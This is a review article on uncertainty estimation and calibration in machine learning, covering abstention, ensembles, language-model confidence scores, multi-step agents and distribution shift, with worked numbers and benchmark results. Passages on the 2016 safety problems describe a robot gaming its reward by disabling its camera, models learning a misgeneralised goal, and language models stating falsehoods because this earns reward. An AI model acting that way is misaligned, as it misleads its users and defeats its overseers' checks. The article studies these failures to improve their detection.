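# Failures of deployed machine learning systems that uncertainty estimation does and does not catch

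## What uncertainty estimation does and what the dispute is about

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning research that estimates how likely a model is to be wrong. Its methods attach a number to each output, which people or other software use to decide whether to rely on it. For example, a chatbot can display a confidence score next to an answer, and a self-driving car can sound an alarm when it meets a situation it cannot handle. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a briefing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the hope that such methods would make a system useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not.

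Uncertainty estimation can help people catch an error only if the error changes the uncertainty estimate. Some of the failures that most worry safety researchers may not change it.

### Training, testing and deployment

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters to make the average error small. Developers hold some examples back from training and use them afterwards to test the model. The score on this held-out data is usually their main evidence when they decide whether to deploy the model, which means using it on cases whose answers nobody has recorded yet.

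In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write the joint distribution of the training data as P(X, Y | source) and that of the data in use as P(X, Y | target), where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. A model is trained to have a low average error on a sample from the source. If the two distributions are the same, a held-out sample from the source is also a fair sample of the data in use, so the test score should match performance in use, apart from chance variation. If the distributions differ, which is called a distribution shift, the model may do much worse in use because training never took its errors on the target into account.

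Held-out testing usually does not reveal the difference, because the held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive in a Boston winter. However many San Francisco recordings its developers hold out for testing, almost none will contain snow.

A good test score can also mislead because the test compares the model's answers with recorded answers, which may poorly reflect what people want. When they do, a model can get a perfect score by reproducing bad answers.

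### Calibration

A confidence score needs a definite meaning before anyone can use it. The usual requirement is calibration: among the answers that a model gives with confidence p, a share p should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer and P̂ is the confidence that goes with it. Rudner and Toner illustrate the idea with a program that looks for disease in scans of the retina. If the program is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans that it rates at an 80% chance of disease do show disease. The number carries information that a bare verdict lacks. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance differently from one with a 30% chance, although a program that names only the likelier class would call both of them healthy.

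Nobody can check the equation exactly on a finite number of cases, so researchers approximate. They sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, compute the accuracy and the average confidence inside each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

This is the expected calibration error, and its best possible value is zero. The result depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such choices can change which of two methods scores better.

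They also stress a more basic limitation, which is that perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for picking out mistakes. A model that is right on 80% of cases and attaches a confidence of 80% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers. A useful score therefore also has to separate the two. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. For the constant 80% model it is 0.5, the same as chance.

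Training a model for accuracy does not also calibrate it. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from the 1990s with a 110-layer network on the same set of pictures. The old model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while the deep network was more accurate but much too confident. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, rescales the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. This changes the confidence without changing any answers, and it worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. However, it assumes that the training, validation and test data all follow the same distribution, so a correction fitted in the laboratory may not hold where the system is deployed.

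### Abstention in a worked case

With abstention, the system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise hands the case to a person or falls back on a safe default. In the standard definitions, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses, coverage is the fraction of cases the system answers, and risk is its average loss on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if higher confidence tends to go with lower loss, also lowers risk.

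Under a rule that goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970, the confidence threshold for answering depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a handover. If a mistake carries a loss of m and a handover a loss of d, answering with confidence p carries an average loss of (1 − p)·m. The system should answer only when that is less than d, which means when p is above 1 − d/m. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 90%.

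Suppose a calibrated model has 95% confidence on 900 inputs and 60% on another 100. It will get 45 of the first group wrong and 40 of the second, for a total of 85 errors. If a person handles every case below 90% confidence, the system answers only the first 900 and makes 45 errors.

Then a change that the model does not detect makes it wrong on 100 of the confident cases, while its confidence on them stays at 95%. The other 800 confident cases produce 40 errors at the old rate, for a total of 140.

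| Situation | Answered | Handed over | Errors among answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 1,000 | 0 | 85 | 8.5% |
| Threshold at 90% | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5.0% |
| Same threshold, 100 confident cases wrong for an unregistered reason | 900 | 100 | 140 | 15.6% |

The error rate has tripled, but the person still receives the same 100 cases. Changing the threshold does not help, because any value above 95% sends the person all 1,000 cases. The calibration error has risen from zero to 9.5 percentage points, but computing it requires the correct answers, which tend to arrive late or never in deployment.

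Abstention can still work well when a system is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied a simple confidence threshold to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using test images from the same source as the training images. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), their system answered on 60% of the images, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses in only 2% of those.

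A system can also abstain for reasons other than a low score. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) separates ambiguity rejection, where the system declines cases where it is likely to make a mistake, from novelty rejection, where it declines inputs that are very unlike its training data. Novelty rejection might have caught the extra 100 errors in the worked case, but only if those inputs looked unusual.

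### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, such as a blurred scan or a symptom that fits two diseases equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more examples would reduce it. The distinction matters in practice because a second scan may resolve the uncertainty from a blurred image, while a disease the model wasn't trained on calls for a specialist.

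The most common way to compute the two uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. With two possible answers it runs from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1 bit for an even split. Training data never pin down the parameters θ of a model completely, so one considers a whole distribution of parameter settings that fit the data and averages their predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two terms:

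H[p(y | x)] = E_θ[ H[p(y | x, θ)] ] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total predictive entropy. The expected entropy, averaged over the individual parameter settings, represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information between the label y and the parameters θ represents the epistemic part and measures how much the predictions differ between settings. Nobody can average over all settings of a large network, so practitioners train an ensemble of several separately fitted models instead. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual number at five to ten, because each model takes a lot of computation to train.

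Two members are enough to see how the formula behaves. Let both judge a scan.

- Both put the chance of disease at 50%. The total is 1 bit, each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is zero. They agree that the scan is unclear.
- One is certain of disease and the other is certain of health. The average is again 50% and the total again 1 bit, but now all of it is mutual information.
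- Both put 99% on disease, and the eye is healthy. The total is about 0.08 bits, the mutual information is zero, and nothing in the formula points to a mistake.

The last case is a shared error. Rudner and Toner warn that several models in an ensemble may give the same incorrect answer, and their agreement then looks like knowledge.

Even when the members disagree, the two terms are less reliable than the equation suggests. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but question the interpretation. A learner that treats every chance of disease between 0 and 1 as equally plausible has no information about that chance, so one would expect it to get the highest possible epistemic score. Yet its score, the mutual information, is about 0.28 bits, while a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to certain disease or certain health gets a full bit. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*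 (2024) makes the related criticism that, with finite data, both terms are only estimates of what further data would and would not resolve, and these estimates can be far off. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), existing estimators of the epistemic term do little better than chance once the data are appreciably noisy.

A deployed language model is a single set of parameters, so there is no disagreement between models to measure. Lin and colleagues note that the formula then sets the epistemic term to zero and counts all uncertainty as noise, including uncertainty that comes from ignorance. The distinction between the two is still useful for thinking about causes, but the numbers reported under these names are less trustworthy.

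### The list of 2016

Safety research had a wider view of failure from early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which shaped much of the field's vocabulary, sorted accidents by where in the design process things had gone wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

The designer of a cleaning robot may have written down the wrong objective. The robot may then knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster and the objective doesn't mention vases (negative side effects), or switch off its own camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, so the robot has to guess which stray objects are rubbish and which are somebody's phone (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the learning can go wrong. The robot may try out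 a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or bring habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) later applied these terms to incidents with real systems and found that they covered a good range of the incidents, but that a fuller account would also need to include the people and institutions around the system.

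The role of confidence scores is clearest under distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones. They wanted a model in such conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. Uncertainty estimation serves the second aim, and robustness research serves the first. Bouniot (2026), in *Robust Machine Learning*, a lecture at the Technical University of Munich, describes robustness as generalisation to unseen inputs, whether these come from a different source than the training data (out-of-distribution inputs) or from someone with bad intentions. A model has classical robustness if it keeps its accuracy on corrupted inputs, out-of-distribution inputs and inputs that an adversary has altered. In the Boston winter, a robust car drives well through the snow, while a car with good uncertainty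 estimates may drive no better than before but slows down and alerts the driver.

Both lines of research thus address failures caused by changed inputs. A wrong target is a different problem. Amodei and colleagues observed that maximising a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", which is the limit in which epistemic uncertainty disappears. The robot with the dead camera may predict with 99% confidence that it will see no mess, and be correct. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) makes the general point for scientific uses of machine learning that every uncertainty estimate is calibrated to one particular quantity, and its guarantees lapse when someone uses it to support a conclusion about another. Harm that arises because the training target is not what people wanted is a specification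 failure, and the measurable quantity that replaces the real aim is a proxy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, accordingly treats defining a system's purpose and verifying that the system works as specified as separate tasks.

The 2016 list has no separate entry for what researchers now call goal misgeneralisation, in which the training target is right but the model learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. Suppose the robot was trained only in offices where the mess was next to the bins. It may have learned to clean up messes or to go to the bins, and its training record would look the same either way. If it learned to go to the bins, then in an office with mess in the kitchen it will steer around the furniture as skilfully as before and arrive at a bin. This is formally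 a case of distributional shift, but it has little in common with the failure of the speech recogniser, which became less accurate.

### The dispute and four questions

The disagreement is about how much of safety research should go into getting models to report their uncertainty. Some researchers would put less into this and study changed inputs, wrong targets and wrongly learned goals directly, because a system may be confident in all three cases. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) look at failures more broadly in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They consider many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems to be quiet and plausible, and they place honest uncertainty in only one of five layers of protection. Others reply that a model can be uncertain about its target as well as its answers. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio (2024) proposes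 that an AI keep a range of beliefs about what a human safety rule means, so that it does not commit to a wrong reading.

How far either side is right depends on the failure. Failures differ in ways that researchers can examine separately, and four questions cover most of these differences.

1. Does the failure show on held-out data? If it does, developers can find it before release with ordinary testing, and a confidence score is a second line of defence. If it does not, the score may be the only warning that anyone gets.

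2. Does the model lose competence? A robot that flounders in a new building usually draws attention to itself. One that keeps its skills and applies them to the wrong end can get much further before anybody notices.

3. Does its confidence fall? Abstention works only if it does, and only if it falls more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. A model that becomes doubtful about everything hands over everything.

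4. Does the failure shrink as models grow? If it does, the ordinary progress of the field will take care of part of the problem, and scarce research effort may do more good elsewhere. The answer for one property need not hold for another. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, deeper and wider networks made fewer errors while their calibration error went up. That was a result about the image classifiers of 2017, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) took the question up again for newer families of models.

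## How well language models know when they are wrong

An image classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, and the highest one serves as its confidence. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each token. The answer to most questions can be worded in many acceptable ways, so researchers first have to decide what counts as the model's confidence in an answer.

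### Where a confidence score comes from

Token probabilities provide a confidence estimate with the least computation. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. Longer answers are harder because the model divides its probability among wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" may each have a modest probability even if the model gives no probability to any other city. Another obstacle is that most leading models do not consistently come with these probabilities, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out.

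One can also ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. However, the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, and no theory links it to the chance that the answer is right.

A slower method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare the answers by meaning. They sample ten answers and use a language model to check which of them imply each other. Answers that do so in both directions go into one cluster. In the simplest version, if p(c) is the share of samples in cluster c, the semantic entropy is

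H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Ten different wordings of "Paris" mean the same thing, so they form a single cluster and their semantic entropy is zero. Entropy over the wordings themselves would be log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Five answers of each kind would give a semantic entropy of 1 bit.

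Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A classifier trained on the model's internal states reached 0.687, and did worse when it was trained and tested on questions from different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

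Its limits follow from what it measures. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only what they call confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that another random draw could change them. They exclude three other kinds of error:

- answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained the same mistake, such as a common misconception;
- false answers that a model gives because they earn it a reward;
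- systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

In all of these cases, the ten samples can agree on the same wrong answer, which makes the entropy zero. Ensembles fail in the same way when their models share an error. The AUROC of 0.790 covers every kind of mistake, so the method must have caught enough arbitrary ones to make up for those it cannot detect. That comparison used models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and newer models may make a different mix of errors.

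### Base models and chat models

Base language models are well calibrated, but the token probabilities of chat models are overconfident. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut recalls hearing both claims made about language models in general, as common knowledge. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by further training, called post-training, which often uses people's ratings of its answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that more capable ones were better calibrated. Plaut stresses that this finding does not carry over to chat models.

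*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. Their training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to one of two possible continuations, but that continuation follows only 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% would reduce the loss to 0.61, so training pushes the model in that direction. Post-training has other objectives, which may not include this correction. OpenAI's published measurements show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

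Calibration does not stop a base model from making things up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well can be expected to produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data indicates how many more are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays occur only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A system could avoid this by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list, but its output would no longer match the distribution of its training text. Post-training moves models some way in this direction, which reduces false statements but worsens calibration.

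In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested how much information about correctness survives post-training. They gave 14 chat models (15 in Plaut's later account) questions from five multiple-choice datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

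The same probabilities were still higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and the difference was larger in more accurate models. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC of the token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

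Mixtral is an exception to the trend. Still, calibration and the ranking of answers by confidence behave differently as capability grows, and the ranking matters more for abstention. A model that puts 90% confidence on all its right answers and 80% on all its wrong ones is miscalibrated, but a threshold of 85% separates them perfectly. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a useful threshold. Models that could decline to answer when their confidence fell below it scored substantially better on a test that deducted one or two points for each mistake. However, the 20 questions were of the same kind as the test questions, and a multiple-choice test is much simpler than most real uses.

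### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach models to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

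They propose that each question come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is above t. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty chosen so that the threshold is t. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Ordinary grading would give it an expected 0.6 points for the same guess.

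The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both answer the first 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first model answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right. Ordinary grading puts the second model ahead by 76 points to 70. With t = 0.75, each mistake loses 3 points, so the second model's 24 mistakes reduce its score to 4, while the first model still has 70.

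Kalai and colleagues want developers of established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few extra hallucination tests would do little to offset all the tests that reward guessing. They also want the question to state the threshold, because a model cannot adjust its caution to match a hidden penalty, and no single model will do best at every penalty.

The argument identifies the incentives but doesn't establish how much of chat models' overconfidence they account for. The proposed rule also needs a usable confidence score. A model that is 98% confident in everything would answer every question whether the threshold t was 0.75 or 0.9.

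### Measurements on the models of 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, already deducts points for mistakes in a test of factual knowledge. The net score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

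Claude Fable 5.2 is right on 79% of the questions, so its net score implies that it is wrong on about 12% and gives no full answer to the other 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right, a share the company calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes close at 8%. Even a model that knows very little can keep its rate low by declining nearly everything it does not know, so the rate is not very informative without the accuracy.

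These figures show whether models abstain, but not whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy. A simple measure of that match is the calibration gap, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines as average confidence minus the share of right answers, so an overconfident model has a positive gap. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that look up evidence before answering. It found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, a gap of about 16 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the straightforward questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

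GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence would be of little use for deciding when it should abstain. On the questions with buried evidence, it gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90% or more, and about 22 of them were wrong. It gave only five answers with a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of those were wrong. Low confidence was therefore informative but rare, and abstaining below 90% would have caught only 4 of these roughly 26 errors.

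Results differ on other tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. The expected calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 had the second-best performance but an error of 0.27, so higher accuracy again did not guarantee better calibration. When GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence level, its calibration error was only 0.008. GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-5.6-sol, but the tasks also differ, so the contrast does not show that calibration is getting worse. It does mean that a threshold chosen for one model and task needs checking before use with another.

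The largest errors appear on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its mean squared error was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of 50% on every conjecture.

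The model's estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or more included four of the nine solutions, a success rate more than three times that of the rest. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that a mathematician can use the estimates to choose what to try first, but not to predict what the model will solve. Some of the overconfidence may come from keeping only conjectures with an estimate of at least 50%, which favours those whose chances the model had overestimated. The AUROC is also imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of them based on related arguments.

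### Conversations

The distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) is harder to maintain in a conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. No amount of training could determine the answer from this question alone, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But the model can ask which country the user means, and uncertainty that a question can remove looks epistemic. If the user does not know either, it becomes aleatoric again.

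Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, conclude that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) is of little help for language-model agents, because the division depends on when the model stops asking questions. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. In their view, researchers should treat missing information from the user as a separate kind of uncertainty. Such gaps are common. In a dataset of Google searches, 56% of the test questions were ambiguous. A larger model would not solve the problem, because the training data doesn't contain what the user left out.

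Kirchhof and colleagues also propose that models explain in words which answers are possible and what would decide between them. But they grant that the old terms remain useful in training, for instance when developers choose which examples to collect, and that a number is better than an explanation when another program has to apply a threshold.

### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching a database, calling other software and asking the user questions. Oh and colleagues tested confidence scores on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. They averaged token probabilities, token entropies or stated confidence over each run of GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and checked how well the average predicted task failure. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, so some scores were no better than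 chance.

One reason is that an agent's uncertainty should change as it works. A booking agent that is unsure of the travel date can ask for it, after which the early uncertainty no longer matters, but an average over the run still includes it. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty late in the run even fell more sharply in failed runs than in successful ones. Better methods are hard to develop because few datasets record where a run went wrong. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four with labels for every turn.

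Multiplying the confidences of the individual steps does not solve the problem either, because they contain no information about how the steps' errors are related. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half of the time, so that a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the task never succeeds.

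The experiments also show that an average over a whole run can hide large errors. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions that required several searches and estimated at each step how likely it was to eventually succeed. Its estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A correction fitted to all steps together made the overall score look almost perfect but left the late overconfidence nearly unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on more of the same questions than the Qwen model (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

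Longer tasks made the drift worse. Lin and colleagues had two smaller models do simulated household chores with a limit of 50 steps. Over the last ten steps, the stated chance of success was 42 percentage points too high for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points too high for Llama-3.1-8B. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most of those still going at step 45 will fail, and a calibrated agent would lower its estimate more than these models did as the steps went by. A forecast based only on the number of steps taken beat both models' estimates on calibration, squared error and ranking. Llama's AUROC was 0.293, well below chance, so its runs were more likely to fail when its stated confidence was higher.

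In the household tasks, Lin and colleagues could also locate the first mistake in each run, because the simulator can compute whether an action moves the agent further from its goal. At that step, the average stated confidence in the action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. Of the runs with a mistake, only 10% for Qwen and 8% for Llama went on to succeed.

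## How changed inputs break a trained model

A confidence threshold that works on the developers' test data can fail after deployment because the data have changed. Some changes are visible in the new inputs, and developers can sometimes correct for them without knowing any of the correct answers for those inputs. Developers can detect other changes only by finding out which of the model's answers were right.

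### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and its correct answer y has two factorisations:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish three kinds of shift by the part that changes:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. A self-driving car meets more snow than its training recordings contain, but a pedestrian in the snow is still a pedestrian.
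- Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each answer. Fewer of the patients who come in are ill.
- Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and answers. The same symptoms point to a different disease because a new virus is going round.

They add that almost every real shift mixes all three in unknown proportions. The distinction is still useful, because the remedies differ.

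Developers can notice a covariate shift without new labels by comparing the new inputs with the training inputs. They can also correct for it if P(y | x) has stayed the same. The survey of distribution shift by Liu and colleagues describes the basic method, importance reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its joint probabilities in the target and the source. With P(y | x) unchanged, that factor cancels and leaves a weight that depends only on the inputs:

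w(x) = P(x | target) / P(x | source)

Suppose snow appears in 1% of a car's training recordings but in 30% of its driving in use. Reweighting the training data to match would count each snowy recording 30 times as much and every other recording about 0.7 times as much. If the recordings contain no snow at all, there is nothing to reweight and the model has to extrapolate. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only worked on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. The robot cannot tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. He also cites a 2019 finding by US accident investigators that a self-driving car had hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify people crossing outside a crosswalk.

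### A disease score in a clinic with fewer ill patients

Label shift has an exact correction. Suppose a disease score calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients are ill is used in a clinic where only 5% are. The disease causes the same symptoms in both places, so P(x | y) is unchanged. If a pattern of symptoms occurs in 20% of ill people and 5% of healthy people, a hospital patient with that pattern has a 50% chance of being ill. Replacing the hospital's illness rate with the clinic's in Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 17%, which is the correct score for a clinic patient with the same symptoms.

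| Per 10,000 patients | Ill, with the pattern | Healthy, with the pattern | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (2,000 ill) | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Clinic (500 ill) | 100 | 475 | 17% |

The model gives these patients a score of 50% in both places, but in the clinic only 17% of them are ill. By Bayes' rule, the odds of illness change by the same factor for every patient:

new odds = old odds × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ old odds × 0.21

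A score of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.21 after correction, or a probability of 17%. A score of 90% becomes 65%. If the hospital orders a further test at a score of 50%, the clinic should order it at an uncorrected score of about 83%.

The correction lowers every score but keeps the patients in the same order. The AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank ill patients above healthy ones, therefore stays the same. A clinic that checked only the AUROC would find nothing wrong.

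The clinic can estimate its share of ill patients, π, without diagnosing anyone. Suppose that at some threshold the model flags 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in the hospital. If those rates also hold in the clinic, the share of patients it flags there is 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π). In the hospital, the model flags 24% of patients. If it flags 13.5% in the clinic, then π must be 5%. The estimate depends on P(x | y) being the same in both places, which the clinic cannot confirm from unlabelled records.

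### A change that the inputs do not show

The chance of illness given the symptoms, P(y | x), also changed in the clinic, but a single number determined the whole change. This isn't true when P(y | x) changes in other ways.

Two clinics can have patients with identical records but different rates of a disease. In one, half of the patients with a certain symptom pattern have the disease. In the other, only a tenth do, because a harmless infection with the same symptoms is spreading there and the records do not include who has been exposed to it. Any correction that uses only the inputs and the model's scores has the same information in both clinics, so it must produce the same answer in both and will be wrong in at least one. Somebody has to diagnose some patients to find out which.

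For the same reason, any confidence score that a fixed model computes from the patient's record will be the same in both clinics, whether it is a probability, the disagreement within an ensemble or a measure of how unusual the record looks. Abstaining based on such a score therefore cannot catch the extra errors.

### Which shifts occur in real data

How serious this is depends on how often P(y | x) changes in practice. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in tabular data (one row per case, one column per variable). They trained models on US census records and traffic data from one place or year, the source, and tested them on data from another, the target. To separate the causes of a loss in accuracy, they compared accuracy on source and target for the inputs that both share. A difference on the same inputs must come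 from a change in P(y | x), and the rest of the loss comes from the changed mix of inputs.

| Task and change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share of loss due to P(y \| x) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
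| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

Among 169 pairs of source and target where performance fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation between inputs and labels accounted for most of the drop in 87.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the change. The income task, for example, uses census answers to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, but those answers do not describe the local economy. College graduates in business and education jobs had quite different chances of a high income in California and Puerto Rico. Photographs and texts usually contain most of what is needed to label them, so the researchers expect such changes to be rarer in image and text tasks.

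The kind of shift also affects how well a held-out test predicts performance elsewhere. Across 22 methods with many settings each, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. The corresponding figure was 84% for a constructed change of age group, where P(y | x) hardly changed.

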